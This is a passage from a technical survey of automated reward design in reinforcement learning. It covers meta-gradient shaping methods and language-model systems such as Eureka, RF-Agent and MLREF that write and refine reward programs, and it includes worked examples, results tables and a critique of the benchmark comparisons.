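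This test is easier than it seems, because a learner can reverse advice that is always wrong, which makes it as informative as advice that is always right. Hu and colleagues report that, with both kinds of advice, learning was faster with a single weight for all states than with any of the three methods. They therefore made the advice right when the pole leaned one way and wrong when it leaned the other. With this mixed advice, the single weight did worse and the state-dependent weights did best.

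Random advice is the best test of whether the method can ignore bad advice, because reversing it doesn't help. Hu and colleagues drew the shaping rewards at random between −1 and 1. With two possible pushes, all three methods reached about 150 steps, more than the other shaping methods but fewer than the 170 that PPO reached with no advice. The random advice therefore still hurt performance somewhat.

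Dynamic potential-based advice, which converts any reward into a changing potential, was one of the methods that failed with reversed advice. Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 that this method can change the best policy, and that the proof that it could not was wrong.

### Waiting until the agent has finished learning

A meta-gradient through one update measures only how a reward affects the agent's next policy, so it misses benefits that appear later. For example, a bonus for entering an unexplored room may help only after hundreds of updates, when the agent finds food there. After one update, the bonus has only drawn the agent away from what it already does well, so the meta-gradient lowers the bonus.

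In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues chose rewards that maximise an agent's return over its whole lifetime. Hu and colleagues credit them with showing that a reward can store knowledge about when to explore and when to use what the agent has found.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use a different solution. They let the agent train until it settles and then ask how the end point would move if the reward changed. Remembering every update along the way would take too much memory, but the end point has a useful property, which is that the agent's average update there is zero. If Δ is that update, then

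dθ/dη = −(∂Δ/∂η) ÷ (∂Δ/∂θ)

Suppose the agent's update is Δ = η − 2θ, so the agent stops changing when θ = η/2. Raising η by 1 raises the update by 1, and raising θ by 1 lowers it by 2, so θ has to rise by ½ to bring the update back to zero. The formula gives the same answer, −1 ÷ (−2), without any record of the agent's earlier updates. In a neural network, the divisor is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Gupta and colleagues approximate its inverse, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters. The formula assumes that the agent has stopped changing, which is only roughly true after a limited number of updates.

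Their reward combines three parts:

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × designer's advice

The first part is a separate learned reward, and the other two are learned weights. The outer level also sets the discount factor γ that the agent trains with, with a penalty for high values. This penalty is meant to favour rewards that give useful feedback immediately. A reward of −1 at every step before the goal is dense, but it doesn't indicate which way to go, so an agent with a low γ would learn little from it.

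Gupta and colleagues compared this method with adding the advice directly and with using it as a potential. In CartPole, where the highest score was 500, the advice was a bonus for copying either a good policy or a bad one. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and scores near 1 are close to optimal. The advice rewarded either the right rocking motion or high speed alone.

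| Task and advice | Learned combination | Advice added directly | Advice as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good advice | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| CartPole, bad advice | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, good advice | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, partly useful advice | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The learned combination always scored close to the best, while each of the other methods failed completely at least once. When the advice was good, it scored slightly lower, at 487 compared with 499.

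The potentials in the last column depend on the action as well as the state, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover them, and the results aren't evidence against ordinary potential-based shaping. The shaping reward was γ times the bonus for the next action minus the bonus for the current one. In the return, the later terms cancel, as they do with ordinary potentials, which leaves minus the current bonus. This lowers the return of actions that the advice recommends, so the agent learns to avoid them. That explains why good advice led to a score of 9 and bad advice to a perfect 500.

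Their other criticism does apply to ordinary potentials. A potential that depends only on the state shifts a policy-gradient agent's return by the same −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes. Gupta and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged, so the potential can only alter the noise. If a task lasts one step and every action earns a reward of 1, the size of each update is proportional to |1 − Φ|. A potential of 1 removes the noise, but a potential of 3 doubles it.

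On a small grid, the task gave the agent a reward of 100 at the goal, and the advice added 50 each time it entered the central square. An agent that received both rewards could collect more by repeatedly entering and leaving the centre, but the method learned a negative weight for the advice there. On a simulated cheetah, the advice was a penalty for effort. Agents learned to run with all the methods under the usual penalty, but when Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times as large, only their method made progress.

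The method also adapts the reward to the learning algorithm. Many policy-gradient programs leave out a discount factor that the theory requires, which biases their updates. Gupta and colleagues prove that a flexible enough reward can cancel this bias exactly. This helps the agent in training, but it can also lead to reward overfitting, since a learner without the bias would receive a correction it doesn't need. Hu and colleagues successfully reused their learned weights with new agents, but on the same task and with the same algorithms.

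### A second agent that produces the reward

Meta-gradients require access to the learning algorithm's internals. Other methods use a second reinforcement learning agent for the outer level, which can treat the first agent as part of its environment. In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021), the second agent decides in which states to add a shaping reward while the first learns the task.

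In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024) use a second agent, the reward agent, to give the policy agent an extra reward at every step. The reward agent sees the state and the policy agent's chosen action, and its own action is the extra reward. The policy agent trains on the task reward plus β times the extra reward, where β is at most 1. The reward agent trains on the task reward alone. Both use standard algorithms, so the method doesn't require differentiating through a learning step.

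This design also keeps the policy changing before the first success, when the environment's rewards are all zero. The untrained reward agent outputs random numbers, which push the policy in varied directions. In MountainCar, these rewards were random for the first 50,000 steps, but by step 100,000 they were higher near the flag.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on ten control tasks, each with a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Their policy agent learns with SAC, so plain SAC is the most informative comparison. They also compared it with PPO, TD3 and three methods that add extra rewards, including Mguni and colleagues' method. The scores are average returns over all of training, so agents that learn early have an advantage.

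| Task | With the reward agent | SAC alone | Best of the six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant crawls a set distance | 67.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Ant crawls further | 64.1 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Arm pushes a cube to a target | 58.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two-legged robot stays upright | 77.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Humanoid stays upright | 160.3 | 4.6 | 159.8 |
| Arm reaches a random point | 103.6 | 45.0 | 110.4 |

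The method had the highest average on eight of the ten tasks, although its lead on the two tasks that involve staying upright was within the margin of error. Its most impressive result was on the cube-pushing task, because the other methods learned almost nothing there.

It is less certain how much of this comes from learning a good reward. A single extra reward changes the policy only slightly, so the reward agent has to detect a very small effect on later task returns. Ma and colleagues found that the reward agent helped more in the first half of training than in the second, which would also be true if much of the benefit came from random rewards. Their ablations don't include an agent whose extra rewards stay random throughout, which would have settled the question. They have no proof that the two agents converge together, and they warn that the reward agent may hinder learning when the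 task reward is already dense.

*Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, by Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, combines a learned reward with an exploration bonus to reach the first success more deliberately. In the comparison of six methods, this one did worse than plain SAC on both crawling tasks, so an exploration bonus does not always help either.

*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the reward agent as a black box that needs more training to converge. It replaces that agent with an estimate of how often visits to similar states have led to success. The program draws the shaping reward from a range of plausible success rates. The range is wide at first, which encourages exploration, and narrows as evidence accumulates. When a humanoid learned to stand, the rewards eventually followed its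 height, which a person can check against common sense. The reward agent did better when an arm had to reach a random point, because its rewards could depend on the chosen action.

### Guarantees, cost and new environments

Bahrpeyma's review, published in August 2026, compares 21 methods that revise an extra reward during training. Six adjust it according to measured performance on the task, including those of Zheng et al., Hu et al., Gupta et al. and Ma et al. None of the six guarantees that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Mguni et al. come closest, with a proof of convergence under certain assumptions. Bahrpeyma stresses that this is a pattern in the literature, and that nobody has shown that a method can't both adjust the reward this way and guarantee the same best policy.

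The two approaches could be combined by learning a potential by meta-gradient and converting it into a shaping reward in the usual way. The benefit would be limited, because Gupta and colleagues proved that such a reward can't change a policy-gradient agent's average update, though it might still reduce noise or help agents that rely on learned value estimates. Much of what the learned rewards contributed in the experiments came from changing what the agent was learning to do, which potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do.

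Recent theory has concentrated on how much computation and data these methods need. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (July 2026) compares earlier results by how many rounds of adjustment they need to get within an error ε of a solution. The number is proportional to ε^(−2.5) for a 2023 method by Hong and colleagues and to 1/ε for a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, so halving the error takes almost six times as many rounds with the first but only twice as many with the second. Neither result covers how much experience the agent has to collect, and both methods need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids second derivatives and lists reward shaping among its uses.

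If the outer level scores the agent only in its training environments, the reward may suit only those environments. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains the agent in one set of environments and adjusts the reward according to the agent's score in another. *ARMS* (2026) learns shaping rewards for teams of agents. The agents share reward parameters, but each agent's reward depends on its own observations and actions.

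Two methods from 2025 that Bahrpeyma describes keep the reward readable to people. Wang and colleagues use a teacher program to adjust the weights of several auxiliary rewards as the student agent's abilities change, and report better results than with hand-designed rewards, both in simulated navigation and on a real off-road vehicle. Kwon and colleagues start from a task written as a logical formula and reward progress through its stages. After each block of episodes, their program revises the rewards if the agent's success rate is below a threshold. Both methods need a person to supply the auxiliary rewards or the formula, but an engineer can see which goal or stage the program has started to reward more.

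## What changes when a language model writes the reward program?

A language model can replace the random mutation of genetic programming with more deliberate changes. It receives the reward program, a description of the task and a record of how the last agent trained, then writes a new version meant to correct a particular fault. The rest of the outer loop, from training the agents to selecting the best candidates, stays the same.

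### Eureka

Most later systems start from the one that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built around GPT-4 and a fast robot simulator. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables, without any existing reward code.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, independently of one another. Each has to return the value of every term as well as the total.
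3. Eureka trains an agent on each candidate and measures the task metric.
4. It takes the best of the 16 and summarises its training run in text, listing the values of each term and of the task metric at regular intervals.
5. The model receives this candidate and its summary, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search lasts five rounds and returns the best candidate from any round. For each task, Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five separate searches, which produced 400 candidates in total.

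In genetic programming terms, this is a population of 16 with a single parent and no crossover. The mutation step has to make up for the lack of other parents and crossover. It has an advantage because a language model that has learned to code rarely writes pure nonsense. If each program independently had a 50% chance of failing to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment, the first batch contained at least one program that ran.

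A reward program that runs can still be a poor one, and the first batch usually scored below the benchmark's human-written rewards. Later rounds improved the scores. Two rounds of 16 candidates gave better results than one round of 32, so the model was making some use of the feedback.

The instructions for using that feedback are general advice that an experienced engineer might give a student. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes during training, the agent is failing to improve it, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it. When Ma, Liang and colleagues gave the model only the task metric instead of the summary of all the terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

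### A reward program and its revision

In the following example, simplified from the *Eureka* paper, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The rotation error is 0 when the object is at the target orientation, and the finger distance is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip.

```python
def reward(rotation_error, finger_distance):
    rotation = exp(-20 * rotation_error)
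    distance = finger_distance
    return rotation + distance
```

The second term has the wrong sign, since it pays the hand more when its fingers are further from the object. Suppose a training run gives these values, which are invented:

| Quantity | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation term | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Distance term | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Successes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

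From the successes alone, the model could learn only that the candidate had failed. The other two rows reveal that the agent was learning, but had learned to move its fingers away. The revised program below merges changes that the original example accumulated during the search:

```python
def reward(rotation_error, finger_distance, spin_speed):
    rotation = exp(-30 * rotation_error)
    distance = exp(-10 * finger_distance)
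    spin_penalty = 0
    if spin_speed > 0.5:
        spin_penalty = exp(-5 * (spin_speed - 0.5))
    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

The model has changed a constant, replaced the formula for distance with one that rewards closeness, and added a term. Random mutation could make each of these changes but would be unlikely to make all three together.

However, the new penalty does the opposite of what its name suggests. It is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.12 at a spin speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at 1.5, so an agent can avoid it by speeding up. This may do no harm in a task that calls for fast turning, but a reviewer who read only the names of the terms would misunderstand the program.

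### The 2023 results

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks come with the Isaac Gym simulator and include running, hovering and opening a cabinet. The other 20 come from a benchmark for pairs of robot hands and include passing an object, pouring from a kettle and stacking blocks. The researchers trained five new agents with each final reward.

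"Eureka: Human-Level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models" reports that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 in total.

In an earlier method, L2R, a language model fills in a template and then calls ready-made reward terms. L2R did about as well as Eureka on easy tasks such as CartPole but much worse on the robot hands, even though Ma, Liang and colleagues had built its terms partly from the human-written rewards. Letting the model write any formula, as Eureka does, evidently helped a good deal.

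Eureka's most famous result was a simulated hand that spins a pen. Eureka first found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. An agent trained on this reward then continued training, with the same reward, on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It learned to spin the pen many times in a row, whereas an agent that began with the full sequence never completed one spin. Humans came up with the staged training, so the reward search only partly explains the result.

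On the Isaac Gym tasks, Eureka's rewards were mostly weakly correlated with the human-written ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet the agent trained with Eureka's reward did much better than the one trained with the human reward.

### Separating structure from constants

Eureka's language model has to choose both the reward formula and its constants. Language models are better suited to choosing the formula. A model can infer that a hand should stay close to an object, but whether a constant should be 10 or 14 depends on details of the simulator and the learner.

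*R∗* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the work. It keeps a population of reward functions made of separate modules. A language model mutates these functions, and crossover exchanges whole modules, such as the term for gripping, between two parents. Crossover is a part of genetic programming that Eureka had dropped. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model for both mutation and crossover, and people judge the results.

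To tune the constants, the model in R∗ writes several critic functions, which compare two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. The system keeps the comparisons on which the critics agree and adjusts the constants until the reward function ranks the stretches the same way. This is preference learning, which usually treats the probability that stretch A is better than stretch B as

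P(A better than B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) is the total reward for stretch A. If the critics prefer A but the current constants give it 2 and B 3, the formula gives A a probability of only 0.27, and the system changes the constants to raise it. One set of comparisons can guide many such changes without a new training run for each.

The constants follow the critics' judgement rather than the task metric, which is the method's weak point. To guard against bad judgement, Li and colleagues keep a comparison only when at least three of five critics agree. But if every critic has to choose A or B, at least three will always agree, so the rule can filter out doubtful comparisons only if critics may also abstain or call a tie. Even so, on eight manipulation tasks, agents trained with R∗'s rewards learned faster and reached higher final success rates than agents trained with Eureka's.

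### Searching a tree instead of following the winner

Eureka passes only one candidate to the next round, so it loses any good ideas in the other 15. It can also get stuck refining a design that has little room for improvement. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores every candidate in a tree. Each node holds a reward function, the reasoning behind it, its score and its training summary, and the node's children are revisions of that function.

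To decide which node to revise next, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Starting from the top, it repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

Q + λ (√(2 log(N + 1) ÷ n) + v)

Q reflects the best scores found at or below the child, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N counts visits to the parent and n counts visits to the child. The term v is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward function is. It helps early on, when every candidate may score zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search.

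Suppose a parent has had eight visits. Child A has had seven visits and has a Q of 0.8, while child B has had one and has a Q of 0.5. Leaving out v, a λ of 0.5 gives A a value of 1.20 and B a value of 1.55, so the search tries B again. Later, when λ has fallen to 0.1, the values are 0.88 for A and 0.71 for B, so the search works on A, the stronger candidate.

The model receives one of five instructions at the chosen node: to change the reward's structure, change its weights, reuse terms from high-scoring candidates elsewhere in the tree, reason about the series of revisions that led to that node, or write a reward unlike the existing candidates. When Gao and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler rule, such as always following the best node, results fell sharply on at least one of three test tasks.

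The RF-Agent paper compares its system with Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, allowing 80 candidates each. Scores are scaled so that the sparse reward gets 0 and the human-written reward gets 1. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, Eureka averaged 0.63 and RF-Agent 1.70. With the larger GPT-4o, they averaged 2.00 and 2.68. A good search therefore seems to matter most when the model is weak.

### Keeping the parts

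A model that rewrites an entire program can spoil a term that was working. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, published in August, try to prevent this by storing the terms separately. Their system keeps a pool of modules, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description of its purpose, and builds every candidate as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + …

In each round, the model may add or delete a module, change a module's code, or replace both its description and its code. The system trains with three versions of the module pool in parallel. It discards versions that score too far below the best result so far and merges the modules of the others. If no version is good enough, it returns to the previous pool. The model also receives an account of the failed attempts so that it can try something else.

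The system must estimate which modules deserve a high weight, but each training run yields only one score for the whole reward. It combines the language model's estimate of each module's importance with the correlation between that module's reward and the task metric during training. It also tries shifting one curve in time relative to the other, because a robot arm may learn to reach for a handle long before it learns to open the door.

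The second estimate can easily be wrong. Once an agent can walk, a bonus for staying upright rises with the distance the agent covers, whether or not the bonus helped it learn. A term that helped in the first minutes of training and then stayed level may look unimportant. Combining the estimates reduces this risk, and Liu and colleagues found that removing the correlation-based weighting lowered the average score on three tasks to 64% of the full system's.

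The evidence for the pool itself is weaker. Without it, the average fell to 73%, but nearly all of the loss came from stacking blocks, where the success rate dropped from 0.313 to 0.085. The 0.313 is an average over five agents whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.244. The pool made no difference on opening a bottle cap.

On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had an average success rate of 0.708, compared with 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent. It did worse than Eureka on seven of the ten, and its higher average comes from large gains on the other three. The choice between them therefore depends on whether Eureka fails on the user's task.

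### One model in three roles

A model that answers the same prompt 16 times may produce 16 similar programs. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the model different instructions depending on its role. The Explorer must propose terms unlike those in the best rewards so far. The Guardian makes small changes to the best reward, such as rescaling a term that is too large. The Evolver combines the best reward with another good one. All three roles draw on a pool of the five best candidates from any round.

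The mix of roles changes over time. After a first round without roles, the second round has 12 Explorers, two Guardians and two Evolvers, and the fifth has eight Guardians, eight Evolvers and no Explorers. This schedule did better than a nearly even split on all four tasks that Chang and colleagues tried. On a task in which two hands remove the cap of a pen, the success rate was 0.90 with the schedule and 0.73 without it.

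The roles change what the model writes. When the task was to turn a cube with a robot hand, the Explorer's candidates averaged 4.9 and varied widely, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8 and varied little. This is expected, since the Guardian starts from the best reward and changes little of it. In another task, lifting a pot with two hands, the first 16 candidates all scored zero. Small changes to a useless reward would not have helped, and the Explorer found a design worth refining.

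Some comparisons are less reliable. Enlarging the pool from five to 16 lowered the final score on the running robot Ant from 7.26 to 3.84, but in another experiment, a search that stopped after its first 16 candidates scored 4.83. The pool always keeps the best reward, so four extra rounds should not make the result worse. Luck in the individual searches probably explains part of the difference.

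### How good were the human-written rewards?

All of these comparisons use the rewards that came with the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning researchers wrote those rewards for tasks they had designed themselves, so the label "expert" is fair. The learning algorithm's settings had also been tuned for these rewards, and Ma, Liang and colleagues left them unchanged, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

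The people who built the benchmarks wrote rewards to make their tasks usable, while Eureka tried 400 candidates per task and selected among them using the same metric that was used to compare them with the human-written rewards. The experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study tried about four. A fair comparison would give a person the same metric and the same number of training runs as Eureka, but none of these papers includes one.

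The Franka Cabinet task, where a robot arm has to open a cabinet, shows most clearly how weak a human-written reward can be. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, agents trained on the human reward succeeded 11% of the time, and those trained on the sparse reward 4%. An engineer who needed the cabinet open would probably have kept improving the reward. The scaled score divides by the difference between these two success rates, which is only 0.07. RF-Agent's success rate of 79% therefore becomes a score of 10.7, while most of its scores on other tasks lie between 1 and 2.

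This one task has a large effect on the published averages. The last column below shows the averages without it, recalculated from the success rates and other raw scores in each paper.

| Experiment | Method | Published average | Without Franka Cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
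| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |
| Chang and colleagues | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The language models' rewards still beat the human ones on average, but by 13% to 64% instead of a factor of two or three. MLREF's reported lead of 25.2% disappears, and Eureka, the oldest method, comes first in that experiment. RF-Agent and R²E still lead in their own papers, but by less. The 52% in the original *Eureka* paper may be similarly distorted, because Franka Cabinet was one of its tasks too.

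Liu and colleagues also took the human scores from the earlier paper instead of training new agents on the human rewards. Eureka scores 12.35 on Ant in their experiment and 5.77 in the one by Gao and colleagues. Longer training or a better language model could explain the increase. If the cause is longer training, agents trained on the human reward would also have scored higher, so the comparison with the human scores is too favourable to all three methods.

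The automatic methods had more trouble on tasks where the human reward was good. Gao and colleagues grouped the two-handed tasks by how well agents did with the human rewards. On the easier group, using GPT-4o-mini and up to 512 candidates, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the human reward's success rate on tasks such as opening a bottle cap and stacking blocks, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human reward. On tasks where the human reward did poorly, all the methods did well.

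People and models can also design rewards together. When Ma, Liang and colleagues gave Eureka a human-written reward as its starting point on several two-handed tasks, the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka alone on every task, even when the human reward was poor. They suspect that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a formula.

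### Training the model that proposes rewards

In the systems described so far, the language model never changes, so it can learn from earlier candidates only while they are in its prompt. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) instead train the model that writes the rewards. The agents are also language models, which act in text-based worlds or solve mathematics problems.

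The proposer is small, with half a billion parameters, and may write only arithmetic. People supply the building blocks. For the household tasks in a text world called ALFWorld, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ measure how well its actions matched its stated intentions in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One reward that the proposer wrote was

g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3

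An agent that completes the task in six steps with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has g₂ = 0.5, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0, so it receives 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

In each round, the proposer writes eight expressions, and each trains one agent. The system measures every agent's success rate v on tasks set aside for this purpose and converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (v − average of the eight) ÷ their standard deviation

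Training then makes the language model more likely to produce the tokens in expressions with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those in expressions with a negative one. Zheng and colleagues used the same policy gradient to train their agents, but here it trains the model that writes the reward. Unlike a true meta-gradient, this gradient doesn't have to pass through the agent's own learning steps, but each of the agent's training runs contributes only a single number.

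One published run on ALFWorld suggests that the proposer learns mainly to avoid rewards that fail. In the first round, four of the eight expressions worked, scoring from 0.850 to 0.895, and four failed, scoring 0 or close to it. Some of the failures had unbalanced brackets, and at least one could never reward success. By the formula above, the working expressions all had an advantage of about 1 and the failing ones about −1, so the update hardly distinguished good rewards from adequate ones. By the fourth round nothing failed, and the average score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87. The best score had risen only from 0.895 to 0.898, which is less than the variation between repeated tests, since the same expression scored 0.875, 0.879 and 0.893 in that round.

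The final agents nevertheless did well on new kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues trained on four of ALFWorld's six task types and tested on the other two:

| Reward | Success on new task types |
|---|---|
| Success only | 29.7% |
| Equal average of the four building blocks | 30.5% |
| RLVMR, with a hand-designed reward for reasoning steps | 56.3% |
| One reward found by the proposer | 65.0% |
| A new reward for each stage of training | 76.4% |

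The last version repeats the search at each stage, starting from the previous stage's best agent, so the reward adapts to what the agent can already do. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, this raised success on familiar tasks from 47.7% to 98.2%. On new task types, success rose only from 30.1% to 31.3%.

The human-designed rewards in this comparison vary in strength. RLVMR is a strong baseline, though its figures come from its own paper and its results on familiar task types are close to those of the single reward. The equal average is a weak baseline. In mathematics, adding points for formatting and visible steps in equal shares lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 59.1% to 54.9%, while the proposer's reward raised it to 60.5%. Anyone who saw that drop would have tried a smaller weight for formatting, but Cheng and colleagues did not test how well such manual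 adjustments would work.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agents reached 79.2% with the best reward found by the trained proposer. When other methods searched the same expressions, agents reached 77.2% with the best reward from a prompted GPT-4o and 76.5% with the best from random search. Agents rewarded only for correct answers reached 75.8%. The average quality of GPT-4o's suggestions did not improve over seven rounds, although its prompt included the scores from the previous round. The margins between the methods are small, but they suggest that a tiny model that learns from its trials can find better rewards than a much larger one that doesn't, at least when the reward is a short formula.

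When the researchers reversed the sign of the formatting term, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight, much as Hu and colleagues' method reversed bad advice. Final accuracy was 77.8%, still above the 75.8% achieved by rewarding only correct answers.

### What the model supplies and what people must supply

People chose the half-billion-parameter proposer's four building blocks, so it adds little knowledge of its own, much like the methods that tune only weights. A large model that writes free-form code supplies the reward terms as well. It has learned enough about objects, joints and simulators to predict that a hand must approach a handle before pulling it. A genetic program would need thousands of training runs to discover this.

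Changing the model shows how much depends on this knowledge. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut MLREF's average on three tasks to 41% of its original value, a larger loss than from removing any of its search mechanisms. On the bottle-cap task, the success rate fell from 0.987 to 0.041. Much of the progress since 2023 may therefore come from better models, which Eureka can also use.

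Language models may have memorized some of what looks like knowledge in the rewards they write. Ma, Liang and colleagues pointed out that the benchmarks were released around September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, or later. But the newer systems use models trained long after the human-written rewards became public, and Eureka's team had also promised to publish all of its generated rewards. If a model's training data included a good solution to the cabinet task, that task will be easy for it. New tasks, like the pen task, are better tests of whether a model can invent a solution.

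The model also needs a list of the variables it may use. Source code is convenient because it includes their names and types, but a written list is enough. The search can recover from a misleading task description because it selects candidates by the task metric. For example, the official description of a task named DoorCloseInward says that the hands must open a closed door, and Eureka passed such descriptions to GPT-4 unchanged.

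Eureka has no protection against a mistake in the metric, which people still have to write. Its rewards did well on the humanoid tasks of Lee and colleagues, but one robot threw the packages it was supposed to deliver.

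## How many training runs does a search need, and what can be done with few?

The same formula gives the cost of any search that tests candidate rewards by training agents:

cost = number of candidates × repeats per candidate × length of a training run

The repeats are the separate agents trained on each candidate to average out luck. Here is the formula for one search of each kind, with the length in environment steps:

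| Search | Candidates | Repeats | Steps per run | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming on CartPole (Gulčíková) | 7,500 | 1 | 20,000 | 150 million |
| Language-model search on a robot-arm task (Eureka) | 40 | 1 | 1 million | 40 million |
| Meta-gradient on an Atari game (Zheng and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 50 million | 50 million |

Gulčíková's best search evolved a population of 500 programs for 15 generations. The 20,000 steps per run are an assumption, based on roughly how many steps a PPO agent needed to learn CartPole with the evolved reward. The Eureka figures come from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which ran Eureka with eight candidates in each of five rounds. The meta-gradient method has only one candidate because it adjusts a single reward while a single agent learns.

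These totals can't rank the methods because CartPole is much easier than the other tasks, but they do show how each method uses its training steps. Genetic programming needs thousands of runs, so it suits tasks with short runs. If each run took a million steps, the same search would take 7.5 billion. The meta-gradient method needs few steps only if its settings work the first time. Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings per Atari game, which comes to 1.2 billion steps before any repeats.

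The number of hours a search takes depends on the simulator. *Beyond Scripted Search* reports average times for one training run on ten tasks with a pair of robot hands. They ranged from 23 minutes for grasping and placing an object to 134 minutes for a task with a kettle, with a mean of about an hour. At that rate, a search with 128 candidates needs about 128 hours of training per task. Most searches train only one agent per candidate because training five would take about 640 hours, or nearly 27 days.

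### How many candidates are enough?

Suppose each candidate independently has a probability p of being a working reward. All K candidates fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.1 and K = 16, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

| Candidates | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
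| 80 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | 72% |

For a 95% chance of finding a reward function that works, a search needs 29 candidates if one in ten works and 299 if one in a hundred does. Raising the success rate tenfold therefore helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. The main advantage of using a language model over generating random programs is that a larger share of its candidates work.

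Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, had GPT-4 write 96 reward functions for the running robot Ant and trained five agents on each. The best reward averaged a score of 10.24. Sixteen rewards averaged above 9, and 15 averaged below 1. If a score above 9 counts as working, p is one in six, so four candidates have a 52% chance of including one that works, and 16 have a 95% chance. Repeats also matter, because agents trained on the same reward can score differently. One reward averaged 4.23 over its five agents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3 to 6.2, so a single training run would have been a poor guide to its quality.

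The formula is too optimistic when candidates tend to fail on the same tasks. If p is 0.2 on half of all tasks and 0 on the other half because the model misinterprets them, the average p is still 0.1, but 16 candidates succeed on only 49% of tasks rather than 81%. More candidates can't raise this above 50%. When the first batch finds nothing, a better task description may help more than a second batch.

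Revising the best candidate can raise p from one round to the next, but it doesn't always. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks with 16 candidates, split into anywhere from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven tasks. A single round did worst on the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), where there was still something to learn from feedback. With 80 candidates, a schedule that shrank from 40 per round to five did no better than one that grew from five to 40.

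### Stopping poor candidates early

Eureka trains every candidate to the end, so it uses as much compute on the worst reward as on the best. Stopping weak candidates early saves most of that compute, but it can discard a good reward, because some rewards produce quick progress that soon levels off while others start slowly and end higher. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of which candidates to keep training as a bandit problem. In the textbook version, a gambler has a limited number of coins and a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each coin played is a bet that also gives information about the machine, so the gambler has to balance trying different machines against playing the one that seems best.

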